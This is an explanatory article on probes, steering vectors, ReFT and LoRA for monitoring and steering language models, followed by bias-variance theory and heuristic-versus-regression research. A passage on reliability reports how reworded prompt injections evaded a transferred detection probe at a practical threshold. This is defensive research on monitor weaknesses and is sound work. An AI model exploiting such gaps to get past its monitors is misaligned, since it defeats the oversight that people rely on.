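# When low-capacity methods should be preferred for steering and monitoring language models

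## What are low-capacity methods, and how do they differ from fine-tuning?

Low-capacity methods for monitoring or adjusting a language model can fit only a narrow range of patterns in data. A typical one is a list of a few thousand numbers that a developer uses to read or shift the model's internal state. Fine-tuning, the usual way to change a model after its initial training, adjusts millions or billions of numbers. Low-capacity methods take little compute to build and run. Some researchers also hope that a method that can memorize little of its training data will work better on inputs unlike that data, but the evidence is mixed.

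### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how it generates text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one an identifying number, and a lookup table turns that number into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms the vector at each position and mixes in information from other tokens. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

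An activation, written h, is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer, and its length is the model's width. Llama 2 7B Chat, the Meta model that Braun studied, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Newer models of similar size often have the same dimensions, including Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) uses both. A width of 4,096 is therefore a reasonable standard for counting parameters.

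A model's weights are the numbers it keeps after training, mostly in large matrices that multiply the activations. The weights stay the same for every input, whereas the model computes its activations afresh for each text. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the update contains as many numbers as the model has weights. That is 175 billion for GPT-3, the example used in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021).

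### Detecting a behavior and changing it

Developers use these methods for detection and steering. In detection, a function takes an activation and returns a score for how strongly some concept or behavior is present. The score itself doesn't change the output, but a developer can use it to block a reply or call in a person. In steering, a function takes an activation and returns a new one, which replaces the original while the model is generating and so directly changes the output.

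A direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering a model toward it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to detect 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models for *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that covers both detection and steering. The classifiers reached an average AUROC of 0.940. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But when Wu and colleagues added each classifier's learned direction to the model's activations to bring out the concept in its text, the average steering score was 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.894 for asking for the concept in the prompt.

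### The four methods and their formulas

A linear probe is a detector with the formula

w·h + b

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by its own weight from the vector w, sums the products, and adds a constant b. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a detection. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) is an early source for the technique, which it applied to image networks. The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression, which adjusts them so that the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A simpler method sets w to the difference-in-means direction, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones.

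A steering vector has the formula

h + αv

where v is a fixed vector and α, the steering factor, sets how hard to push. Braun's procedure for finding v shows the common recipe. A prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One copy of it ends with the impatient answer and another copy with the patient one. Braun recorded the activation at the answer token in both, subtracted one from the other, and averaged such differences over 250 prompts. Adding the result at the same layer during generation should make the model more impatient, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Developers can also find v by optimization, starting from random numbers and adjusting them until the steered model assigns high probability to the responses they want.

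Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, trains a small function that edits activations at chosen layers and token positions while the model's weights stay frozen. Its low-rank form in *ReFT* (2024), called LoReFT, is

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R contains r unit-length directions in activation space, all at right angles to each other. The rank r is often a small number such as 4. Rh gives the activation's current coordinates along those directions, and Wh + b gives the target coordinates, with W and b learned in training. The bracketed term is the difference between the two, and Rᵀ maps that difference back to the full activation space. After the edit, the activation has exactly the coordinates Wh + b along the r directions and is unchanged in every direction at right angles to them. If W equals R, the terms in h cancel and the edit reduces to Rᵀb, a constant. Every steering vector is therefore a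 special case of LoReFT, which can also learn edits that vary with h.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes weights instead of activations. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (α/r)BA

where A squeezes the matrix's input down to r numbers and B expands them again to full size. Training moves only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model begins exactly as it was. Once training ends, a developer can add the product BA into W and run the model at its original speed. (The letters follow the papers and so clash. W in LoReFT is a small new matrix, while W in LoRA belongs to the model, and the two formulas with an α use it for different scaling constants.)

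These methods differ in whether the change they make depends on the input. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses steering vectors, LoRA and ordinary weight updates as versions of one equation, in which each adds some change to a layer's output. For a steering vector, the change is αv, which is the same for every input. For LoRA, it is a multiple of BA times the input, so it can be large for one text and close to zero for another. LoReFT's edit also depends on the input. A probe doesn't change the output. A rank-1 LoRA adds one fixed direction at varying strength, so it comes close to a steering vector when the strength hardly varies.

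The same change to an activation can alter a model's behavior a great deal on one text and very little on another, because the layers that follow are nonlinear.

### Counting parameters

| Method | Formula | Change to the activation | Trained numbers at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | h + αv | Same for every input | 4,096 |
| Linear probe | w·h + b | None | 4,097 |
| LoReFT, rank 4, one layer | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | Depends on the input | 32,772 |
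| LoRA, rank 16, one square matrix | W + (α/r)BA | Depends on the input | 131,072 |
| LoRA, rank 16, four square matrices in each of 32 layers | W + (α/r)BA | Depends on the input | 16,777,216 |

In LoReFT, R and W each hold 4 × 4,096 numbers and b adds 4 more; editing more layers multiplies this total. In LoRA, A and B each hold 16 × 4,096. The last row assumes that a developer adapts the four matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, the part that moves information between tokens, and that all four are square, as Hu and colleagues treat them. Its total equals the number of entries in one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, or about a quarter of one percent of a seven-billion-parameter model. LoRA therefore trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but about four thousand times as many as a steering vector contains.

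### Why the count is an imperfect measure of capacity

A method's capacity is the range of input-output relations it could fit. Parameter count is a rough guide to capacity.

A vector of 4,096 numbers follows its data less closely when a developer computes it by averaging than by optimization. In an average of 250 differences, each example contributes 1/250 of the result, no matter how poorly the vector works for that example. Optimization keeps adjusting the vector to reduce its error on the examples it handles wrongly, including those with wrong labels or incidental quirks of phrasing.

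Training a method on meaningless labels tests how closely it can follow data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) trained standard image classifiers on pictures with randomly assigned labels, and the networks still fitted them. Even a linear probe on activations of width 4,096 can fit any pattern of yes and no labels on up to 4,097 examples, unless the points are arranged in a special way. Probe training sets are often much smaller than that, so logistic regression without regularization can fit them perfectly, including any noise, whereas averaging is not guaranteed to.

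Regularization, which pulls fitted values toward a default, narrows the gap. The 2016 experiment started a long debate about how networks that can fit anything still generalize. A recent review, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), discusses one possible answer, that regularization may confine training to a manageable part of what the network could express. Alpman and Altun note that a logistic regression probe trained on balanced, centered data converges to the difference-in-means direction as regularization grows. Changing the regularization can therefore move a probe with 4,097 parameters anywhere between a simple difference in means and a close fit to the training data, without changing the number of parameters.

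A recipe may also estimate many quantities that never appear in the finished probe. Linear discriminant analysis, a classification method, starts from the difference in means and corrects it for directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. Unlike difference-in-means, it requires a covariance matrix, which records how each pair of activation entries varies together. This matrix had 2.4 to 4.7 million free parameters for the models in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), and it has about 8.4 million for activations with 4,096 entries. Errors in those estimates affect the probe's direction, even though the finished probe is no bigger than any other.

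Steering vectors of equal size also perform very differently. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuned vectors as more effective than those that need no optimization. In the AXBENCH results, however, fine-tuned vectors scored both above and below the difference-in-means vector, which needs no optimization and had an average steering score of 0.239. Wu and colleagues trained two other vectors of the same length. The one they trained for detection and steering together scored 0.543, while the one they trained only to make the desired responses more likely scored 0.026. Bao and colleagues attribute poor results like the latter to holding the steering factor at 1 during training, which they say does not produce effective vectors.

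A very small count of trained parameters can also make a method look less capable than it is. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built a version of LoRA in which a handful of trained numbers control fixed changes to matrices throughout the model. Using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they trained 13 numbers and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Supervised training on worked answers reached 83% with the same 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that supervised training has to absorb every detail of a written answer, including many that are irrelevant to getting it right, while a reward carries little information beyond what matters.

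Parameter counts also leave out the choice of settings. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering factors for every concept and kept the one that did best on half of their test instructions. Choosing a layer involves a similar search. Both searches fit the method to data, though only mildly compared with training millions of weights.

Capacity is still a useful idea. As Braun explains, a flexible family of edits can represent the right one but may fit chance features of a small sample, while a plain offset is easy to estimate but may not be able to represent the right edit. Statisticians call this the bias-variance tradeoff.

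### Distribution shift and reliability

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers use to build a method and the data they later apply it to. Out-of-distribution test data comes from a different source than the training data.

Inputs may differ from the training data in topic, as when a developer trains a probe on requests for help with weapons and users then ask about poisons. They may also have the same content in a new format. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), for example, researchers optimized a steering vector of 2,048 numbers on 48,000 examples to make a model compute a numerical function of some integers. On new inputs of the same kind, the steered model's predictions explained about 39% of the variation in the correct answers. When the researchers wrote the same integers as English words, the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

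Probes may also be used on longer texts than they were trained on. Alpman and Altun tested probes for prompt injection, which is text that smuggles instructions into a model's input, on documents of about 4,000 tokens. Probes trained on short texts scored an AUROC of 0.77, below the 0.84 of a plain word-frequency classifier, and the cause is not established. Other shifts are smaller. When Alpman and Altun moved from one public collection of short injection prompts to another, the median AUROC of probes trained on the first collection fell from 0.999 to 0.950, a drop many users could accept.

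A method can succeed on average but be unreliable on individual inputs, even without any distribution shift. For steering, Braun measures the effect on a single input by taking the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behavior, subtracting its score for the opposite answer, and calculating how much this difference grows when the vector is added. The average effect is the mean over many inputs, while reliability concerns the share of inputs on which the difference shrinks. A developer who looks only at the mean cannot tell whether an average gain of 1 comes from a gain of 1 on every input or from a gain of 4 on half of them and a loss of 2 on the rest. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 datasets and found several in which the vector steered the model the wrong way on almost half of the inputs, even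 though the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions.

In detection, AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working monitor uses only one, usually set to keep false alarms rare enough that people don't switch the monitor off. Alpman and Altun gave an attacker 20 attempts to reword the end of each injection to evade a probe they had carried over from another model. The AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, but at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the probe caught just half of the attacks.

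## Why can a cruder estimate predict better than a fitted one?

The bias-variance tradeoff is between two kinds of error that statisticians can separate exactly. Their sizes determine whether a crude method or a close-fitting one predicts better.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a method learns from a training sample to predict a number y from an input x. Let g be the average of y for that input, which is the best possible prediction if the aim is a small squared error. Let f be the method's prediction, and let f̄ be the average of f over many training samples of the same size. The error on a new example is then

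y − f = (y − g) + (g − f̄) + (f̄ − f)

Here y − g is random noise in the new example, g − f̄ is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction, and f̄ − f comes from the particular training sample. Now square both sides and average over new examples and training samples. The products of different terms drop out, because the noise is unrelated to the training sample and because y − g and f̄ − f both average to zero. This leaves

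expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

where the bias is f̄ − g and the variance is the average of (f − f̄)². No method can remove the noise, so methods compete only on bias and variance.

*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) is the usual source for splitting expected squared error into squared bias, variance and noise. It notes that on a small sample, a method with a rigid form can predict better than a flexible one even when the true relation doesn't have that form. The derivation assumes that training and new examples come from the same distribution. If the data change after training, the true relation may change too, and none of the three terms includes the resulting error.

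Brighton and Gigerenzer's *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* illustrates this with London's weather. They fitted polynomial curves to the temperatures on 50 random days of 2000 and used them to predict the remaining days. Curves of higher degree always fitted the 50 days better, but a curve of degree 4 predicted best. They also invented a place whose true temperature curve had degree 3. With samples of 30 days, curves of lower degree were biased, and variance grew as the degree rose above 3. Brighton and Gigerenzer use the same reasoning to explain why simple rules of thumb, which amount to very strong prior assumptions, can predict better than fitted models.

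### A fixed guess against an average

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 12 and one forecaster always guesses 10. The squared error is 4, all of it from bias. A second forecaster averages n independent measurements, each with a noise variance of 100. This average is unbiased, so its expected squared error equals its variance, 100/n. That is 10 with 10 measurements, 4 with 25, and 1 with 100. The fixed guess therefore has a lower expected squared error when there are fewer than 25 measurements.

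A mixture does better than either. If the forecaster gives weight w to the average and 1 − w to the guess, the expected squared error is

4(1 − w)² + 100w²/n

and the best weight is w = n/(n + 25). With 25 measurements, the forecaster should weight the two equally, which cuts the error from 4 to 2. With 100 measurements the average deserves a weight of 0.8, and the error is 0.8 instead of 1. So the crude guess is still worth something after the average has overtaken it, although finding the exact weight requires knowing how wrong the guess is.

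### Ridge regression

Ridge regression applies the same idea to a model with many weights. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that minimize the squared error on the training data. Ridge regression minimizes

squared training error + λ × (sum of squared weights)

When λ is zero, the method fits the data fully. As λ grows, the weights shrink toward the default value of zero, which lowers variance and raises bias. The forecaster's mixture is a ridge estimate whose default is 10 instead of zero. Its best λ is 25, the noise variance of 100 divided by the squared bias of 4.

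Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, worked out the best setting for regressions with many inputs. They assumed that every input has a small, random, independent effect. With p inputs, n examples, noise variance σ² and true weights of total squared size α², the best penalty per training example is

(p/n) × σ²/α²

Doubling the number of examples halves the best regularization strength, and doubling the noise variance doubles it. The best estimate is therefore close to a full fit when the dataset is large, and stays near the default when the dataset is small or noisy. This scaling depends on the assumption of random effects. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) shows that zero regularization can be best, even with noisy data, when the true weights are larger along the directions in which the inputs vary most.

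Developers rarely know the noise or the true weights, so they try several penalties and keep the one that works best on held-out data. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes this procedure for logistic regression probes on models including Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty. *Regularization in High-Dimensional Regression and Classification via Random Matrix Theory* (2020) treats both as ways of shrinking the fit along the main directions of the data, and proves that under similar assumptions no method of this kind beats ridge regression with the best penalty.

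A penalty that controls variance may remove the need to restrict the model at all. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this by fitting three polynomials to each of three problems: one of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with a penalty that rises with the degree of each term. The penalized polynomial matched or beat the others at every sample size. Wilson therefore calls the bias-variance "trade-off" a misnomer, because a flexible model with a suitable preference for simple solutions can have both low bias and low variance. This result depends on choosing well what to penalize, and for a probe that means choosing which directions in activation space to penalize.

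### Estimating one direction among 4,096 numbers

Suppose a developer has n labelled activations of width d = 4,096, half from each of two classes, and computes the difference-in-means direction. The classes' true means are a distance of 4 apart, and within each class every entry has independent noise with variance 1.

Each class average uses n/2 examples, so each of its entries has an error variance of 2/n. Subtracting one average from the other doubles this to 4/n. Over all d entries, the squared length of the error comes to about 4d/n, compared with 16 for the true difference. A random error in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the true difference, so the squared lengths add, and the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about

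√(16/(16 + 4d/n))

With 200 examples, the error has a squared length of 82, and the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.40 with the true one. With 2,000 examples, the squared length falls to 8.2 and the cosine rises to 0.81. Two unrelated directions in this space would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so even 200 examples provide considerable information about the true direction. A probe that used the true direction would classify 97.7% of new examples correctly, compared with 79% for the direction estimated from 200 examples and 95% for the one estimated from 2,000.

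Linear discriminant analysis has to estimate 8.4 million distinct covariance entries from the same examples. Two hundred activations contain only 0.8 million numbers, and even 2,000 contain slightly fewer than 8.4 million. The method then inverts the covariance matrix, which magnifies the errors in its smallest eigenvalues. The regularized version adds λ to every diagonal entry before inverting. As with logistic regression, a very large λ gives the difference-in-means direction, while a λ near zero gives the full correction.

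Dobriban and Wager derived the accuracy of this whole family of classifiers. For the example above, their formulas give these expected accuracies:

| Labelled examples | Difference in means | Correction with λ = 1 | Full correction, λ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 93% | 88% |
| 4,500 | 96% | 95% | 71% |
| 8,192 | 97% | 96% | 91% |
| 40,960 | 98% | 97% | 97% |

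With 4,500 examples, the full correction does worse than a plain difference in means from 200. The example favors the simple method as much as possible, because the entries are uncorrelated and there is nothing to correct. But the table shows how much the unnecessary correction hurts performance here, and that a moderate λ avoids most of the harm.

Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, proved a more general result. They compared linear discriminant analysis with a rule that estimates each entry's variance but ignores all correlations. When the number of entries grows much faster than the number of examples, the worst-case accuracy of discriminant analysis falls to that of a coin toss. The rule that ignores correlations loses only a limited amount of accuracy if the true correlations are not too extreme.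 Bickel and Levina mention leukaemia data with fairly strong correlations between genes, where ignoring them still worked much better.

### When averaging loses

The difference in means can also fail badly. Suppose that one of the 4,096 entries has a noise standard deviation of 20 instead of 1 and carries no information about the class. With 2,000 examples, the estimated difference in that entry will typically be off by about 0.9. The probe multiplies this error by the entry's value, which adds noise with a standard deviation of about 18 to a score whose class averages are only 16 apart. Accuracy falls from 95% to about 67%. The correction with λ = 1 would still reach about 93%, because a variance of 400 is easy to detect with 2,000 examples.

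Dividing each entry by its own variance would also solve this problem. But it would not help if the same noise ran along a direction spread evenly over all 4,096 entries, since each entry's variance would then rise by only about a tenth. In a similar case from Bickel and Levina, where every pair of entries has the same positive correlation, the worst-case accuracy of a method that ignores correlations also falls to chance as the number of entries grows.

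Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, found the same divide when they varied the ridge penalty for data vectors with more entries than there were examples. If no direction has much more variance than the others, their bounds on the error fall steadily as the penalty grows, and plain averaging is best. If one direction dominates, averaging is no longer best, and a fit with no penalty can give the lowest error. In one simulation, they used 30 examples and gave one direction ten times the variance of all the others combined. When the vectors had several hundred entries, any penalty increased the error.

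Before choosing a method, a developer can check whether a few directions account for most of the variance in the activations. A sample far too small to estimate the whole covariance matrix is still enough to find such directions, and a lightly regularized correction acts mostly on them. For example, in a simulation by Dobriban and Wager with 500 entries, 500 examples and strong correlations between neighboring entries, the unregularized correction did poorly and a mildly regularized one did well.

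### Double descent

Geman and colleagues concluded in 1992 that machines could not learn complex tasks without carefully designed biases, because flexible methods would have too much variance. Modern networks seem to be counterexamples, since even those flexible enough to fit random labels predict well after training on real ones.

Researchers often describe this behavior with a curve called double descent. As a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises to a peak around the point where the model is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. The curve became well known in 2019, but Wilson traces it to at least 1989 and reproduces it with linear models.

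Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. With 200 training examples, noise of variance 1, and p uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the variance of least squares is about p/(200 − p) when p is below 200. This is 1 at 100 inputs and 19 at 190. When p is close to 200, only one set of weights nearly fits the data, and those weights must be very large to fit the noise. When p is above 200, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, finds the smallest set if it starts from zero. The variance of that solution is about 200/(p − 200), which is 20 at 210 inputs, 1 at 400 and 0.05 at 4,096.

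The decomposition into bias and variance therefore still holds, but variance does not always rise with the number of parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, also makes this point, and warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalize better. In the regression above, the smallest weights at 4,096 inputs lie only in the 200 directions that the training examples cover, so they recover about 5% of the squared size of the true weights, and bias is enormous even though variance is tiny. Very large models predict well when most of what matters for prediction lies in directions that the data cover well.

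Noise and regularization affect the size of the peak. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports that the peak grows with the share of wrong labels. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to a nonlinear network and finds that a stronger regularization penalty reduces overfitting on small samples, though it cannot determine exactly when double descent occurs. In experiments on arithmetic with wrong labels, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) finds settings in which choosing a better penalty may help more than enlarging the network.

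Accounts differ on whether language models show the effect. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find it, probably because ordinary training already includes enough regularization to prevent it. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) lists language models among the systems that show it, when training reuses a limited dataset many times. Both can be right, because they describe different training conditions. A small set of labelled activations is closer to the second case.

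### Why large models can generalize, and what that means for small datasets

Wilson's explanation is that large networks can represent very complicated solutions but tend to settle on simple ones. He cites evidence that larger models, once trained, can compress to a smaller size than smaller models can. A classical bound makes the connection between simplicity and prediction precise. If a trained model takes k bits to describe, then with probability 1 − δ its true error rate exceeds its training error rate by at most

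√((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

The bound depends on how simple the chosen solution is, not on how many others the model could have represented. With enough data, it can be informative even for large networks. Wilson mentions a network with millions of parameters for which such a bound guarantees an error rate below 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

For a few hundred labelled activations, the bound is almost uninformative. Describing a probe with just one bit for each of its 4,096 entries gives k = 4,096. At n = 200 and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a gap of 2.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the gap to 0.1 would take about 142,000 examples. Probes can do far better than this guarantee because of how well the data suit them, and the difference in means does so in the table.

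Double descent affects probes more directly. With 200 examples, the full correction separates the training data perfectly and its accuracy is still within about a point of that of the difference in means, so a perfect fit is not in itself a sign of failure. Accuracy is most at risk when the number of examples is close to the width of the activations. In the table, going from 2,000 to 4,500 examples lowers the accuracy of the full correction from 88% to 71%. A developer might blame the new data for this drop, but the cause is the missing penalty.

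The success of large networks depends on plentiful data and on a bias toward solutions that suit the task, so it doesn't show that a large adapter will learn well from 200 examples. But LoRA training starts from the unchanged model, which is a sensible default, and stopping early keeps the result close to it. An adapter with 16.8 million trained weights may therefore have much less variance after brief training than its size suggests. How much less depends on the learning rate, training length and task, so developers have to measure it on held-out data.

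## How well have simple rules done against fitted models?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have compared rules of thumb with regressions fitted to the same data. The rules have often predicted as well as the regressions or slightly better, especially with small samples. Much of this advantage disappears when the regression is fitted to more data, uses a suitable regularization penalty, or starts with the correct direction of each cue.

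### Tallying and take-the-best

Two rules account for most of this research. Both choose which of two objects has the higher value on some criterion, such as which of two houses sold for more. They rely on cues, which are features that tend to go with a high value. Here is an invented example with five yes-or-no cues:

| Cue | Validity | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good neighborhood | 0.92 | yes | yes |
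| Large floor area | 0.90 | yes | no |
| Garage | 0.75 | no | yes |
| Fireplace | 0.65 | no | yes |
| Built recently | 0.60 | no | yes |

A cue's validity is its success rate in past comparisons. If 20 earlier pairs of houses differed in floor area and the larger house sold for more in 18 of them, the validity of floor area is 18/20, or 0.90. Pairs with equal floor areas don't count.

Tallying counts the cues in favor of each house. House A has two and house B has four, so tallying picks B. Take-the-best checks the cues in order of validity and stops at the first one that only one house has. Both houses are in a good neighborhood, so the rule moves on to floor area, which favors A. It picks A without checking the garage, the fireplace or the age of the house.

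A linear regression gives each cue a weight and adds up the weights. Suppose it gives floor area 0.5, the garage 0.2, and the fireplace and age 0.1 each. Leaving out the neighborhood, which adds the same amount to both houses, House A scores 0.5 for floor area and House B scores 0.4 for the other three cues. If a different sample of sales had produced a weight of 0.35 for floor area, the regression would have picked B.

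Both rules are equivalent to linear models with fixed weights. Tallying gives every cue a weight of 1. Take-the-best matches a model with weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, where each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so later cues can never overturn an earlier one. The rules therefore need much less from the data than regression does. Tallying needs only the direction of each cue, such as whether a garage raises or lowers the price. Take-the-best also needs the order of the validities. Regression needs a weight for every cue, and each weight depends on how that cue varies with all the others.

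### Equal weights and an unfair test

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared ways of predicting how faculty would later rate graduate students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's college correlated 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments. The equal weights also did better than regression weights estimated on half the sample and tested on the rest.

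Dawes and Corrigan had reported similar results in 1974, and other researchers found that even random weights could perform almost as well as regression. Gigerenzer and Brighton report in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that people at conferences told Dawes the results were impossible, and that a journal first rejected the paper as "premature".

Gigerenzer and Brighton point out a flaw in these early comparisons. The researchers cross-validated the regression, fitting it to one half of the data and testing it on the other, but did not cross-validate tallying. Tallying weights all cues equally, so it has no weights to estimate, but someone still has to decide whether each cue raises or lowers the prediction. If those directions come from the whole dataset, tallying has an advantage over the regression because it has already used the test data.

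### The 20-dataset contest

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) ran a fairer test on 20 datasets, ten of them from a regression textbook. One task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) describes the design. For each dataset, Czerlinski and her colleagues randomly chose half of the objects and used them to estimate everything a method needed, including the cue directions for tallying. They then made a prediction for every pair of objects in the other half, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

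In the main comparison, they turned every numerical cue into a yes-or-no cue by splitting it at the median. They also ran take-the-best and regression on the original numbers. The average shares of correct predictions were:

| Method | Yes-or-no cues | Original numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 73% | – |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | – |
| Linear regression | 68% | 76% |
| Minimalist | 65% | – |

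Naive Bayes combines the validities of all the cues as if the cues were independent. Minimalist is take-the-best with the cues in random order.

Regression fitted the training halves better than tallying but predicted the test halves slightly worse, the usual sign of overfitting. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per comparison on average, against 7.7 for tallying and regression. When Gigerenzer's group described take-the-best in talks, experienced decision theorists who were asked to guess the outcome typically expected it to fall 5 to 10 percentage points short of regression.

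The advantage of take-the-best over regression depends on splitting the cues at the median. A yes-or-no cue for floor area, for example, treats a house just above the median the same as a mansion. With the original numbers, both methods became more accurate and tied at 76%, which is still impressive for a rule that decides on a single cue.

Naive Bayes beat both take-the-best and regression on yes-or-no cues. It uses every cue and its validity, and ignores only the correlations between cues. Its result suggests that regression lost accuracy mainly by estimating how the cues vary together, and that take-the-best gained little from looking at fewer cues.

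Gigerenzer and Brighton report further evidence for this explanation. They describe a variant of take-the-best that accounts for dependencies between cues by ranking them by conditional validity, which is a cue's success rate in the pairs that earlier cues leave undecided. The variant is otherwise the same as the original, but it was worse at predicting which of two German cities is larger and did only about as well as several machine-learning methods.

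They also compared the two versions in artificial environments where they knew the true relation and could separate bias from variance. The variant predicted better in an environment where the cues were uncorrelated, and the original predicted better in one where every cue was tied as closely as possible to the criterion. In both cases, nearly all of the difference came from variance rather than bias. So ignoring dependencies doesn't always reduce variance, even when it introduces no bias.

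### Very small samples and the importance of direction

Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison on 19 of the datasets with training sets of only two to ten objects. Take-the-best on the original numbers was the most accurate method at every size except with two objects, where tallying was slightly more accurate. With seven objects, it predicted 74% of pairs correctly, close to the 76% it reached when trained on half of each dataset. Regression on the original numbers needed six objects to beat minimalist and nine to beat tallying.

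Seven objects are far too few to rank the cues reliably. In training sets of up to eight objects, take-the-best was more likely to put all three of the best cues in the wrong place than to get even one of them right. Yet these mistakes had little effect on its accuracy. Across repetitions, the correlation between its accuracy and the quality of its cue order never rose above 0.2.

Getting the directions right was far more important. With two training objects, the correlation between accuracy and the number of correct directions was between 0.6 and 0.7. Directions are also easy to learn. The chance of estimating one correctly was about 0.6 with two objects and 0.8 with ten.

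People often know without any data whether a cue goes with higher or lower values of what is being predicted. Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked participants for these directions in ten of the datasets, for example whether cities with high unemployment tend to have more homelessness. In most of the ten, take-the-best did as well with the participants' directions as it would be expected to do after learning a cue order from half of the objects.

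### When tallying does well

Einhorn and Hogarth looked for the conditions that favor equal weights in 1975. As Gigerenzer and Brighton summarize their findings, tallying succeeded when

- the criterion was hard to predict, with a linear model explaining half of its variation or less
- there were ten or fewer objects for each cue
- the cues were correlated with each other.

A hard-to-predict criterion and a small sample both increase the variance of estimated weights, while equal weights don't vary at all.

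Correlated cues help tallying in two ways. They make regression weights harder to estimate, because the data contain few cases in which one cue changes without the other. If two cues have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated weight is about five times as large as with uncorrelated cues. Correlation also makes the exact weights less important. Suppose the correct weights for two equally variable cues are 3 and 1. The correlation between the unweighted sum and the correctly weighted sum is 0.89 if the cues are uncorrelated, and rises to 0.99 if the cues have a correlation of 0.9.

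If the limit of ten objects per cue also applied to probes, 40,000 labelled examples would still count as a small sample for a probe that reads 4,096 activation entries. But unlike with Dawes's cues, nobody knows in advance whether each activation entry should raise or lower the prediction.

### Portfolios, customers and bail

Investors face a similar problem when they divide money among N funds. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for working out the best division, which depends on each fund's expected return and on how the returns vary together. He used the 1/N rule for his own retirement savings, putting an equal amount into each fund.

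DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared 1/N with 14 optimizing models on seven investment problems, in a study that Gigerenzer and Brighton describe. The models estimated their parameters from ten years of data, chose a portfolio for the next month, then moved the ten-year window forward by a month and repeated the process. Of the 15 strategies, 1/N came

- first on certainty-equivalent return, which is the guaranteed return that an investor would value as highly as the risky portfolio
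- second on turnover, which measures how much trading a strategy requires
- fifth on the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk.

None of the optimizing models consistently earned better returns than 1/N, the rule of dividing money equally among N funds, partly because they have to estimate so many quantities. With 25 funds, the basic version of Markowitz's method needs estimates of 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances, but ten years of data contain only 120 monthly returns per fund. Still, four strategies did better than 1/N on a standard measure of performance.

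Gigerenzer and Brighton also cite a similar result in marketing from Wübben and Wangenheim (2008). Managers often assume that customers who have bought nothing for nine months won't return. This rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a statistical model designed for the purpose.

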